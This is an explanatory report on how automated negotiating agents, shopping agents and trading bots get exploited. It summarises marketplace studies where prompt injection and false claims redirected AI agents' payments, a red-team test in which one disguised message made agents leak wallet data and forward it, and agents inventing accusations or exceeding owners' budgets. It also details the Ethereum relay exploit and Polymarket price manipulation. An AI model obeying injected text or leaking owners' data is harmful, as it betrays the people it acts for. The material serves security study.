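Inject+Voss needed instructions on how to use the information it extracted. Language models often don't figure out how to use such information without help. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of a large Qwen model negotiate car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery date, warranty and colour. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other side's priorities.

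The informed sellers did not use the list as a good negotiator would, by giving way on points that mattered little to them and asking for something valuable in return. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal, the sellers' average result fell from 0.446 without the list to 0.402 with it, while the buyers' rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The sellers' decline is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the list helped them. The share of their negotiations that ended without a deal also rose, from 13% to 22%.

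The sellers' written reasoning often identified the buyers' priorities correctly, but the sellers then tended to move their offers in the direction the buyers wanted without getting anything in return. The final price was almost the same whether the seller or the buyer gave up its preferred car model or interior. When both sides had to name something they wanted in return before each offer, individual proposals looked better, but the deals were no more efficient.

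Language models may still be effective exploiters when they can't reason from a target's preferences to a good plan, because the profit search tries many approaches and keeps the profitable ones. The Go exploiter found the cyclic attack in much the same way, without anyone explaining why KataGo would miss it. The same weakness also makes a model a more attractive target, because a seller that gives way without asking for anything is easy to profit from.

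The first price named in the car negotiations predicted the final price much better than either side's actual priorities did. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique et al., 2025) found the same in simpler sales between copies of one model, where the correlation between opening and final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An exploiter could try to profit from this just by making an ambitious first offer, which is outplaying and involves no deception. But these were the models' normal opening offers, so the correlations don't show how far an extreme offer could move the price before the other side walked away.

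Defenders have a similar difficulty using what they learn about an opponent. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents negotiate a series of projects while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. Agents that kept trust scores for the others identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone did not significantly improve their results. Agreement rates rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the researchers also told the agents how to use the scores when making proposals and voting.

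## Marketplaces where agents buy and sell for people

If the other side's agent bargains better, an owner can get a worse price and never find out, even if that agent was not trained to exploit others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured how much a weaker agent costs its owner, and whether the owner notices, in a market for employees' own belongings.

### Trading real belongings

In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office had AI agents buy and sell for them. Each employee had $100 to spend. Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave, and their answers shaped the agent's prompt. The agents then listed items, made offers and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service, without consulting the employees.

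Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Deals were binding in only one market, and participants didn't learn which until after they completed a survey. Agents in that market closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

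Everyone in the market with binding deals was represented by Opus, so nobody lost real money to a better agent. The evidence about Haiku comes from the two markets that used both models, where the agents negotiated over real belongings but the deals weren't binding.

Anthropic compared prices in two ways. The simpler one compared the prices of 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once by Opus and once by Haiku. The other used regression, a statistical method, to estimate separately how the seller's model and the buyer's model affected price. It covered all 782 deals from the four markets and compared each item's price only with that same item's price in other markets.

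| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Seller's price, 44 matched items | $3.64 higher | 0.011 |
| Seller's price, regression | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Buyer's price, regression | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. In the regression, the weaker model cost its owner roughly 12 or 13% of the average price of $20.05, whether it was buying or selling.

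The gap was sometimes much wider. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and several agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for it and settled for $35.

Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own trading partners, so the regression may overstate the effect on price if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. Finding good opportunities also benefits an owner, but it is a different skill from bargaining well with a given partner.

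These were all cases of outplaying. Both models came from the same company, neither had trained to beat the other, and Anthropic had not made the market especially competitive. The owners who did worse may still have gained from trading, since someone who gets $38 for a broken bike may well prefer the money to the bike. The targets of the profit search in the previous section, by contrast, accepted deals that were worse than no deal.

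Telling an agent to bargain hard did not help much. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference fell to about $1 and was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less, either. However, the employees had only stated how they wanted their agents to bargain and had not searched for the most profitable prompt.

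### Whether the owners noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The fairness average can hide disagreement, because ratings of 1 and 7 also average to 4. A more direct test is how the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other ranked their results. After seeing their results from all four markets, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test, so participants may have had a mild preference for Opus that the study was too small to detect.

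The rankings also depended on which items each agent had bought and sold. A participant who wanted a particular snowboard might reasonably choose the market where their agent found one, even at a worse price. (In one case, an agent bought its owner the exact snowboard he already had.)

Ordinary customers would probably find it even harder to notice a weak agent. These participants could compare four outcomes, while a customer usually sees one price and can't know what a better agent would have paid.

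### Losses that need no attacker

Weak agents also make mistakes that have little to do with their opponent's skill. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models bargained over real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. The seller knew an estimate of the item's wholesale cost, the buyer had a budget, and both knew the retail price. They had up to 30 rounds to agree. The models ranged from the old GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, so the error rates come from models well behind those of late 2026.

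Every model sometimes broke its owner's limits. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, exceeded the buyer's budget at an overall rate of 11.8% and sold below cost at 7.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price. Some budgets were deliberately set too low to cover even the wholesale cost, and in those cases the correct move was to walk away.

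Other buyers overpaid while staying within budget. Some with a budget of 120% of the retail price paid more than retail. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget early on and the buyer revealed it, despite having been told not to unless necessary. The seller then based its offers on that figure. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake.

Buyers with more money bargained less, even when they didn't pay above retail. The average discount was nearly 9 percentage points smaller at the largest budget than at the smallest, because buyers tended to accept any price they could afford. Some buyers kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, until the 30 rounds ran out. These deadlocks were most common for weak buyers with low budgets, especially Qwen2.5-7B.

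A hard spending limit in the payment system would prevent purchases over budget, and a similar check could stop a seller from accepting a price below cost. Neither check would make a buyer look for a better price within its budget. An owner might get a better price by giving the agent a target price and leaving the full budget out of its prompt, although Zhu and colleagues did not test this.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much money people lose by using a weaker model. Their baseline was DeepSeek-R1 negotiating with itself, and they then replaced one side with GPT-3.5 or one of two Qwen models. Across 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal, the weaker buyers paid about 1 to 2% more, and the weaker sellers received about 7 to 14% less.

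The paper describes the sellers' figure as lost earnings, but it is the change in the sale price, so the loss of profit is larger. For example, a seller who pays $70 for an item and sells it for $94 makes $24. If a weaker agent accepts a price 14% lower, about $81, the profit falls to $11. A weak agent therefore hurt sellers much more than buyers in this study, whereas the two effects were about the same in Project Deal.

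### Choosing among dishonest sellers

In a real marketplace, a buyer's agent must also decide whom to deal with, and some sellers may lie to it. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market to study this. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents. For example, a customer might want particular Mexican dishes at a restaurant with outdoor seating, or particular services from a building contractor.

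The customer's agent could search for businesses, send messages, receive offers and pay. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of the requested items, and one that missed any requirement was worth nothing. The customer's gain was this value minus the price paid, so the researchers could calculate the best possible purchase and compare each agent's choice with it.

When the agents received only the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Customers did worse when their agents received more search results. In the restaurant market, going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small share of the extra businesses.

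The researchers then had some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Three versions tried to mislead agents with false credentials, invented popularity or frightening claims about competitors. Two others used prompt injection, one with a plain order to choose the business and the other with a fake emergency that warned agents away from its rivals.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted all five kinds of manipulation almost completely. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant, though the fake emergency had some success against Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B were vulnerable to several kinds, and prompt injection often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business. False credentials and false claims of popularity also worked well on GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

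Qwen3-14B rarely paid the dishonest businesses, but only because it rarely managed to pay anyone. An agent can look safe in this kind of test because it can't complete purchases.

The businesses did not adjust these manipulations after a failure, so Sonnet 4.5's result may overstate how well it would resist a determined attacker.

### The advantage of answering first

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, which a business could exploit without lying or giving orders. Depending on the model and the market, they chose the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. GPT-4.1 was the least biased, at best choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, always chose the first offer in some conditions.

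The businesses in this test appear to have been identical, in which case taking the first offer cost the customer nothing. But the customer would overpay if the fastest business charged more than the others. Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses might then invest in faster replies instead of better products or lower prices. Requiring the agent to collect several offers before it can pay could help, but that delays the purchase, and the agent must still compare the offers properly.

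### A message that passed from agent to agent

Agents in a marketplace can also affect one another long after the original attacker has stopped. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each working for a person. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of GPT-5. They could post in a forum, send private messages, trade goods and use their owners' digital wallets.

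In one hijacking attack, the researchers sent one agent a single message disguised as a game. It got the agent to reveal private wallet data and forward the message to another agent, which did the same. The message reached all six agents in the test group, then returned to the first and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. This used over 100 language model calls, which the victims' owners paid for. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

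Huang and colleagues later wrote that such messages had spread through more than 100 agents. The detailed account supports only the claim that one message spread through all six agents in a group, on a platform with more than 100 agents.

Another attack damaged an agent's reputation. The researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false accusation against another and encouraged a few other agents to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of these agents invented further evidence. A business could use the same method against a competitor wherever agents rely on reputation to choose trading partners.

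Checking a claim with other agents did not always help, because the attacker could control those agents too. In a third attack, three fake accounts posed as independent auditors and vouched for one another. Many agents gave them private information, but some refused, reasoning that agreement among several accounts proved nothing.

Some resistance to attacks also spread among the agents. One agent wrote a popular post about protecting privacy, and others later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. This was an uncontrolled observation on one platform, so it's unclear how much the post contributed. Microsoft Research recommends firmer protections, such as limits on how far and how fast a message can travel, and records of what each agent told the others.

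### Evidence from live commerce

Project Deal used real people's belongings and preferences, and the participants could say how they felt about the results. But they were 69 colleagues, represented by two models from their own employer. The simulations could include dishonest businesses and hundreds of agents without harming anyone, and could measure losses against a known best choice. But the simulated customers' needs and values were invented, so the simulations can't show how much a real person would mind a particular mistake.

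Better haggling may matter little in ordinary online retail. According to Practical Ecommerce, online sellers are unlikely to earn significantly more by using better agents. Agents can't haggle at a shop with fixed prices, but a dishonest description or a fast offer could still steer a buyer's agent to the wrong shop.

Retailers also disagree about how much access to give shopping agents. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026), so some trade between agents cannot yet happen.

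People have caused real losses by manipulating a selling agent. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes how Wall Street Journal journalists talked an agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Huang and colleagues add that the journalists showed the agent fabricated documents.

As of late 2026, there seems to be no public record of one shopping or selling agent causing another a similar loss in live consumer trade. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such losses are rare, because owners who don't notice a bad deal won't report it.

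## Ethereum trading bots lured into a 25-million-dollar trap

Losses to a hostile trader are easier to see in cryptocurrency, where completed trades go on a public record. In April 2023, an attacker took between $20 million and $25 million from a few automated traders on Ethereum, a public network for exchanging digital currencies.

The victims were sandwich bots, programs that buy just before someone else's purchase and sell just after it. The case shows how much an attacker can earn from a target with predictable moves. It is not an example of machine learning going wrong, because these bots mostly follow rules that a programmer wrote and do not learn from data.

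### How a sandwich bot earns money

Ethereum runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that grows by one block of transactions at a time. A new order first waits in a queue that anyone can read, so a bot can see a purchase before it happens.

The seller is often a liquidity pool, a program that holds two currencies and swaps one for the other. A common type sets its price so that the product of the two amounts stays constant. Each purchase therefore makes the next one more expensive.

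Suppose a pool holds 1,200 tokens and $12,000, which makes the starting price $10 a token, and ignore fees. A buyer places an order to spend $3,600. If nobody interferes, the buyer gets about 277 tokens at $13 each. Here is what happens if a sandwich bot sees the order and buys first:

| Step | Dollars in the pool | Tokens in the pool | What the trader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12,000 | 1,200 | |
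| The bot spends $2,400 | 14,400 | 1,000 | 200 tokens |
| The buyer spends $3,600 | 18,000 | 800 | 200 tokens |
| The bot sells its tokens | 14,400 | 1,000 | $3,600 |

The bot makes $1,200, and the buyer pays $18 a token instead of $13.

Buyers can limit the damage by setting a minimum number of tokens they will accept, because the order fails if the bot pushes the price too high. If the buyer sets no minimum, the bot earns more by spending more. It could spend $108,000 on tokens before the buyer's order goes through, leave the buyer with three or four tokens, and then sell its own for about $111,565. It would keep almost the entire $3,600 order as profit, but it would briefly need 30 times that amount.

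That is safe only if the buyer's order comes next. Suppose someone who already owns 1,080 of the tokens sells them at that moment instead. At the starting price they were worth $10,800, but the bot's purchase has raised the price so much that they now sell for $108,000, which is everything the bot spent. The bot's own tokens are then worth at most a tenth of what it paid.

### The Salmonella token

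A trader had already exploited the bots' trading patterns in 2021 with a token named Salmonella. According to Steptoe's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), a defence motion in the later criminal case, the token looked ordinary, but its code paid anyone except its owner only 10% of what a trade should have returned, while signalling that the full amount had arrived.

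The trader set up a pool for the Salmonella token and placed orders that looked worth sandwiching. Bots bought the token and then could not resell it. The trader reportedly made about $250,000. One of the victims then built a similar trap and caught many more sandwich bots.

A bot's owner could avoid this trap by trading only in well-known tokens. That precaution would probably not have helped in 2023, because the deception lay in the orders rather than the token. The indictment calls the tokens in that case illiquid, meaning hard to sell, but the defence says they traded widely on several exchanges. *Post mortem* (2023) by Flashbots, the research organisation that developed the software involved, also describes the pools as fairly liquid.

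### How the 2023 trap worked

The attacker had to control a block to change which order came next. Ethereum gives that power to validators, participants who each deposit 32 ether (the network's currency) and take randomly assigned turns proposing blocks. According to the indictment, about 90% of validators used MEV-Boost, a Flashbots program that lets them sell the job of filling a block to specialists.

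A sandwich bot that uses this system sends its trades to a builder, which combines them with other transactions into a block. The builder passes the block to a relay, an intermediary that the builder and the validator both trust. The relay shows the validator only the payment on offer and a header, a short summary of the block. The validator must sign the header before the relay releases the block's contents. A validator able to read the block and still change it could separate the bots' trades from one another.

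The indictment accused two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, of finding a way to do that. CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024) reports that prosecutors said the brothers set up 16 validators, chose three traders who ran bots, and then used test orders to learn what would make those bots trade. This was the same kind of preparation as the Go exploiter's practice against a frozen KataGo, except that it took place in the live market.

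When one of their validators was due to propose a block, the brothers allegedly placed eight bait orders. Flashbots reports that the orders set no price limit, which invited the bots to commit large sums, as in the $108,000 example. At trial, prosecutors presented one trade in which a bot paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25 (Chowdhary, 2026, *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*).

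The bots' trades reached the relay inside a finished block. The validator signed a header in which two important fields contained only zeros. The relay checked the signature but not whether the header was valid, so it released the block's contents.

The validator could now build a different block. It kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait orders with sales of the same tokens the bots had just bought at inflated prices. The attacker received the money the bots had paid into the pools, and the bots' own sales failed.

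According to the indictment, the bots' instructions gave them some protection by allowing the first purchase only if the bait order and the resale followed immediately. Steptoe objected that the purchases should then have been impossible. They were probably possible because the builder enforced this condition when it assembled the block, but each trade was also valid on its own. Anyone who could read the block could therefore copy the purchases and drop the rest.

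The zeros in the header also kept the relay's block from competing with the attacker's altered block. Normally the relay publishes its own block at once, and a validator's altered version has to catch up with it. This time the other computers on the network rejected the relay's block because its header was invalid.

The penalty for signing two conflicting blocks is usually about 1 ether, according to Sigma Prime's *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC*. That was then worth less than $2,000, too little to deter anyone who expected to make millions.

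Prosecutors put the loss at about $25 million, and Flashbots put it at about $20 million. The 12 seconds cited in most accounts is the time Ethereum allows for one block. The planning took months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency*.

The attack needed both the predictable bots and the flaw in the relay. If the relay had been sound, the bait orders would have lost money to ordinary sandwich trades. The validator would also have found much less to take in the block if the bots had been more cautious. A bot that capped its spending on any one opportunity would still have fallen for the bait, but it would have lost a limited amount.

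### Repairs and further weaknesses

Most relays had the same flaw. Flashbots learned of the attack on the morning of 3 April and released a patch less than four hours later. Patched relays hand over a block's contents only after they have successfully published the block themselves.

That evening, the relay teams found a related weakness. A validator could ask for a block so late in its 12-second turn that it missed the turn but still saw the contents. If the same validator was due to propose the next block, it could use what it had seen. The relays began to refuse requests made more than two seconds into a turn, then extended the limit to three seconds because honest validators were missing their turns. As Flashbots points out, a relay can't tell an honest validator that is slow from one that is late on purpose.

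The repairs had side effects. The first patch slowed the relays down, according to Flashbots' *Note on increased number of forked blocks/missed slots* (2023), and the network began to produce more competing versions of the same block. Paradigm's *Time, slots, and the ordering of events in Ethereum Proof-of-Stake* counts five patches in the days after the attack. It attributes a brief period of instability on 6 April to the patches combined with existing delays and validators' own strategies.

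On 21 April, the attacker wrote to three Ethereum developers and researchers describing another method of attack, which relay records show nobody had used. Miller (2023) reports in *Disclosure* that the attacker asked them in return to use the name "low-carb-crusader" instead of "sandwich the ripper". Sigma Prime, which makes software for validators, later disclosed and fixed another variant.

KataGo's developers had a similar experience when they patched their program against one exploiter and researchers trained another. The relay was easier to repair in one respect, because a programmer could identify the missing check and add it. None of these patches made the bots less predictable. Flashbots could only urge the bots' owners to consider how much money their strategies put at risk.

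### The criminal case

Prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud and conspiracy to commit money laundering. Each charge carried up to 20 years in prison. Wire fraud is a scheme to obtain money or property by deception over electronic communications. The deception must be material, which roughly means it could influence the recipient's decision.

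The Department of Justice described the scheme as tampering with the process that millions of Ethereum users rely on. It said the brothers fraudulently gained access to private trades, altered them and refused to return the money. It also said they set up shell companies and searched online for the crimes listed in the indictment. This evidence may show that the brothers expected legal trouble, but it doesn't identify any lie they told.

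At trial, the government's main answer was that the brothers had lied by acting as validators at all. According to DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group that filed a brief supporting the brothers, the government argued that anyone who serves as a validator implicitly promises to behave as a legitimate one, and that the brothers broke that promise. The group replied that validators accept no terms of use, and that Ethereum relies on rewards and penalties because it expects participants to act in their own interest.

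The defence had argued from the start that nobody deceived the bots. The brothers never communicated with the bots' owners, and at least a builder and a relay stood between them. The bots lost the money in trades their owners had programmed them to make, while trying to profit at the expense of the traders whose orders they saw. Many people in the industry consider that practice manipulative. Nobody appears to have been prosecuted over Salmonella.

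The bots' owners could be predatory traders and still be victims of fraud. The bots made the losing trades themselves, but that doesn't settle much, because fraud victims usually hand over the money themselves too. The prosecution had a harder time identifying a false statement and showing that it had made a difference.

In July 2025 the court refused to dismiss the charges because it needed more facts to decide whether the brothers had fair warning that their conduct was criminal, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grads Charged in $25 Million Ethereum Heist Must Face Trial* (2025). The trial that November ended in a mistrial because the jury deadlocked. A mistrial ends a trial without a verdict and leaves the charges in place.

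### What the judge decided

On 16 November 2026, US District Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers of all charges, and there will be no retrial. She concluded that the evidence showed no material misrepresentation, even when read as favourably to the government as possible. The money laundering charge also failed because it depended on the proceeds of fraud.

The header with the zeros was the most obvious falsehood in the case. Chowdhary quotes Clarke's finding that the false fields "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". The relay did not check those fields and would have released the contents to anyone who signed. Clarke accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost, but that did not make it fraud.

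The zeros did affect other computers, which rejected the relay's block because its header was invalid. This left the attacker's version unopposed, so the false fields gave the attacker an advantage without deceiving anyone.

Under this reasoning, a lie to a machine could still be fraud. Clarke asked whether the false data changed what the relay's software did, which suggests that a lie could count if a program checked it, accepted it and acted on it. Oddly, prosecutors might have had a better case if the attacker had fooled a weak check than if the relay had no check.

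The bots did act on the bait orders. But Clarke found nothing false in the brothers' trades themselves and noted that no regulated market's rules had forbidden them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*. So placing an order that a bot will misread is not automatically a false statement, at least on a network without such rules.

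Prosecutors had compared the baits to spoofing, in which a trader places orders they plan to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. US courts have treated spoofing as fraud, but the DeFi Education Fund argues that those cases depended on exchange rules that traders had agreed to follow, under which an order signals a genuine intention to trade. If that is right, the same bait could be lawful on Ethereum but fraudulent on a futures exchange.

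Toon (2026) reports the acquittal in *Code is Law*, but that slogan goes further than the case did. In its broadest form, it means that nothing a program permits can be illegal. The defence expressly did not argue this, and Clarke said she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or whether it broke laws other than those charged. Her decision does not bind other judges.

It also has little bearing on attacks that use plain false statements. In test games in *Profit is the Red Team*, the attacker posed as an auditor to cheat a company's purchasing agent. If an agent took real money this way, prosecutors would not have to look for an implied promise.

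## Prices moved to deceive trading algorithms

The Ethereum attacker profited from knowing how the sandwich bots would respond to an order. In January 2026, a trader on Polymarket took money from another group of equally predictable bots.

On Polymarket, a prediction market, people trade shares in the possible outcomes of an event. Shares in the correct outcome pay $1 each and the rest pay nothing, so a price of 70 cents implies roughly a 70% chance. Some contracts are bets only on whether a cryptocurrency's price will be higher at the end of a short period than at the start.

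### Buying the outcome

On Saturday, 17 January, the trader, known only by the account name @a4385, chose a 15-minute contract on the cryptocurrency XRP. According to CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity*, the account bought so many "up" shares that their price reached 70 cents, even though XRP had fallen by about 0.3%.

Many of the sellers were market-making bots, which constantly offer to buy and sell to earn the difference between the two prices. With XRP down and little time left, 70 cents looked far too high for an "up" share. McCarthy explains in *Prediction Markets Face a Pricing Infrastructure Problem* that the bots treated the price as a mistake and kept selling.

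Two minutes before the contract ended, a wallet reportedly linked to the trader bought $1 million of XRP on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. XRP rose by about 0.5%, which put it above its starting price. The "up" shares paid out, and the trader then sold the XRP.

The bots had the right price for XRP, and selling at 70 cents would normally have been a good trade. But they wrongly assumed that the buyer couldn't change the result. The trader did not need to lie to the bots or give them instructions, so this was closer to outplaying them than to misleading them.

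### What the trade earned

Press reports put the trader's profit at $233,000 and the cost at $6,200, which would be a return of almost 38 times. But the two figures don't belong together. For the one contract that the reports describe in detail, the sums are:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| 77,000 shares at an average of 48 cents | $36,960 |
| Payout at $1 a share | $77,000 |
| Gain on the shares | $40,040 |
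| Gain after the reported cost of $6,200 | $33,840 |

*Polymarket trader nets $233K on XRP's 5% dip* attributes all $233,000 to this contract, which could not have paid more than $77,000. CoinMarketCap reports that the trader repeated the tactic in several quiet weekend markets. The $233,000 must therefore cover multiple contracts, perhaps six or seven if the others were about the same size.

The $6,200 also excludes the money at risk. It appears to be mainly the trader's loss from pushing XRP's price up while buying and down while selling, and equals about 0.6% of the $1 million purchase. The trader needed that $1 million and nearly $37,000 more for the shares. If the push had failed, the shares would have been worthless and the trader would have lost about $43,000 in total. At these prices, the tactic makes money only if it works more than 56% of the time.

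Most of the details come from pseudonymous traders posting on social media. One of them, PredictTrader, wrote that some owners shut down their bots in time, while others lost their whole balance. One bot account reportedly lost a year's profits. The reports don't establish whether the exploiter, @a4385, was a bot or a person trading by hand.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

A single episode doesn't show how common this tactic is. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) looked for it in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which launched on 12 February 2026. Polymarket records its trades on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate each account's gains and losses. They studied about 16,000 contracts up to 8 April and compared Bitcoin trading on Binance in those weeks with trading there in the summer and autumn of 2025, before Polymarket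 had any such contracts.

After the launch, large one-sided orders began to arrive on Binance in the last ten seconds of each five-minute period. The gap between buying and selling in those seconds, relative to the rest of the period, was about 50% larger than before the launch.

In about 6% of contracts, the "up" shares still cost between 40 and 60 cents ten seconds before the end, so a small move in Bitcoin's price could decide the result. The final burst of trading was about 3.9 times as large in these contracts as in the others. About a quarter of the price move then reversed within ten seconds, compared with a tenth in the others. Traders who have learned something about Bitcoin's value tend to move its price permanently, whereas a manipulator needs the price to be high or low only when the contract settles.

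Dai and colleagues then called a contract manipulated if its final burst, relative to its normal trading, was among the largest 10%. In these contracts, a side with at least a 90% chance of winning lost 34% of the time when the burst went against it, compared with 1% for a side with the same odds in the other contracts.

That comparison shows that large late orders could decide a contract, but it is weak evidence of why people placed them, because an honest rush to sell Bitcoin would also turn some winners into losers. The better evidence of intent is that the bursts grew when the contract launched, were largest in close contests and partly reversed afterwards.

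The bursts could also have come from market makers who had sold a lot of "up" shares and bought Bitcoin to offset their risk, pushing up its price without meaning to. Dai and colleagues reject this explanation for two reasons. The bursts overturned many contracts that were almost decided, by which point a market maker has hardly any risk left to offset. They also came all at once, whereas a market maker's risk builds up gradually over the five minutes.

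### Who won and who lost

The researchers divided the accounts into three groups. These are their total gains and losses before fees:

| Group | Accounts | Manipulated contracts | Other contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Everyone else | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

An account counted as a manipulator if it traded in at least five manipulated contracts and made at least $2,000 on them in total. Because the label depends on profit, some of these accounts may just have been lucky. The group only broke even in other contracts, but that does little to rule out luck, since lucky accounts would probably have done the same. The definition also misses any manipulator who spread small profits over many accounts, so the $8.2 million is a rough estimate.

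In the XRP reports, the losers were mostly bots. Here, the market makers lost only $0.6 million in the manipulated contracts and earned five times as much in the others. They seem to have protected themselves by withdrawing orders. In close contests, the number of shares on offer near the current price was about 64% lower in the last ten seconds than it would otherwise have been.

The third group, which Dai and colleagues treat as retail traders, bore most of the losses. It includes every account that fits neither of the other definitions, so some could be bots that trade differently.

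### Why a manipulator should not push every time

As a group, the accounts labelled as manipulators lost money in 38% of the manipulated contracts. Manipulating prices more often would not necessarily have earned them more, because in Dai and colleagues' mathematical model, a late purchase moves the price less when other traders suspect that a manipulator made it.

In an example using their formulas, suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $1 more or $1 less than its starting price, and there is a 40% chance that any ordinary order comes from someone who knows which. After one sale, the market's estimate of the value falls by 40 cents. A purchase just before the close would normally bring the estimate back to where it started.

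Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the last trader is a manipulator who buys regardless of the asset's value. The same purchase then leaves the estimate 8 cents below its starting point, or 28 cents below if the chance is 50%. A manipulator that takes part too often becomes predictable and earns less each time it pushes the price, so it has to choose how often to trade.

In the model, the risk of manipulation also hurts people who buy the contract honestly. Traders in the asset can see that someone has bought "up" shares, but not whether that person plans to push the price. They become suspicious of any late purchase, so the closing price is slightly less likely to favour the buyer. Only a manipulator can make up for this, by pushing the price.

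### Longer contracts

Polymarket's 15-minute Bitcoin contract showed much weaker signs of manipulation. The extra late trading on Binance was about 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and the researchers detected no effect on the price and no reversal. Bitcoin has more time to move away from its starting price in 15 minutes, so fewer contracts end close enough to that price for a push to change the outcome.

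The XRP contract also lasted 15 minutes, yet the push worked. The two findings are compatible because XRP is a smaller market than Bitcoin and trading was unusually thin that weekend. McCarthy reports that XRP's price differed between exchanges by more than 0.18% at one point that day, when the usual weekday gap for major cryptocurrencies is below 0.05%. An average over thousands of Bitcoin contracts could also hide a few successful pushes.

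McCarthy argues that contracts should settle on a price drawn from many exchanges, so that an attacker would have to trade on all of them. (McCarthy's employer, Kaiko, sells such prices.) But according to Dai and colleagues, Polymarket's 15-minute contracts already settled on a combined price. This offered limited protection because other traders quickly close price gaps between exchanges, so a big enough order on Binance can move the price everywhere.

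### Settling on an average

Polymarket's contracts had settled on the price at a single instant. On 14 August 2026, a few weeks after the first version of the Dai paper reached the press, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on the average price over the final 60 seconds. A push that lasts ten seconds moves that average by only a sixth as much as it moves the price at a single instant.

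Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with 79 days under the new rule and found that the pushes had stopped working. Before the change, when a late burst of trading went against a side with at least a 90% chance of winning, that side lost 27% of the time. Under the new rule, it lost 2.5% of the time, about the same as in contracts with no burst. Late trading was also no longer heavier in close contests.

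The manipulators' profits also almost disappeared. Before the change, 921 accounts met the researchers' definition of a manipulator, and together they made $7.4 million on manipulated contracts. Under the new rule, the same accounts made $8,000 on such contracts. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, since a group chosen for its past profits usually includes some lucky accounts, and about two-thirds of the group had stopped trading the contract. The change in outcomes is stronger evidence because it does not depend on which accounts the researchers chose.

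This repair has held up better so far than the patches to KataGo. The researchers checked whether manipulators had started to spread their orders over the whole minute, and found little sign of it by the end of October. Polymarket made the old attack unprofitable by changing the market's rules, without having to improve anyone's bot. The developers of a Go program don't have that option, because they can't change the rules of Go.

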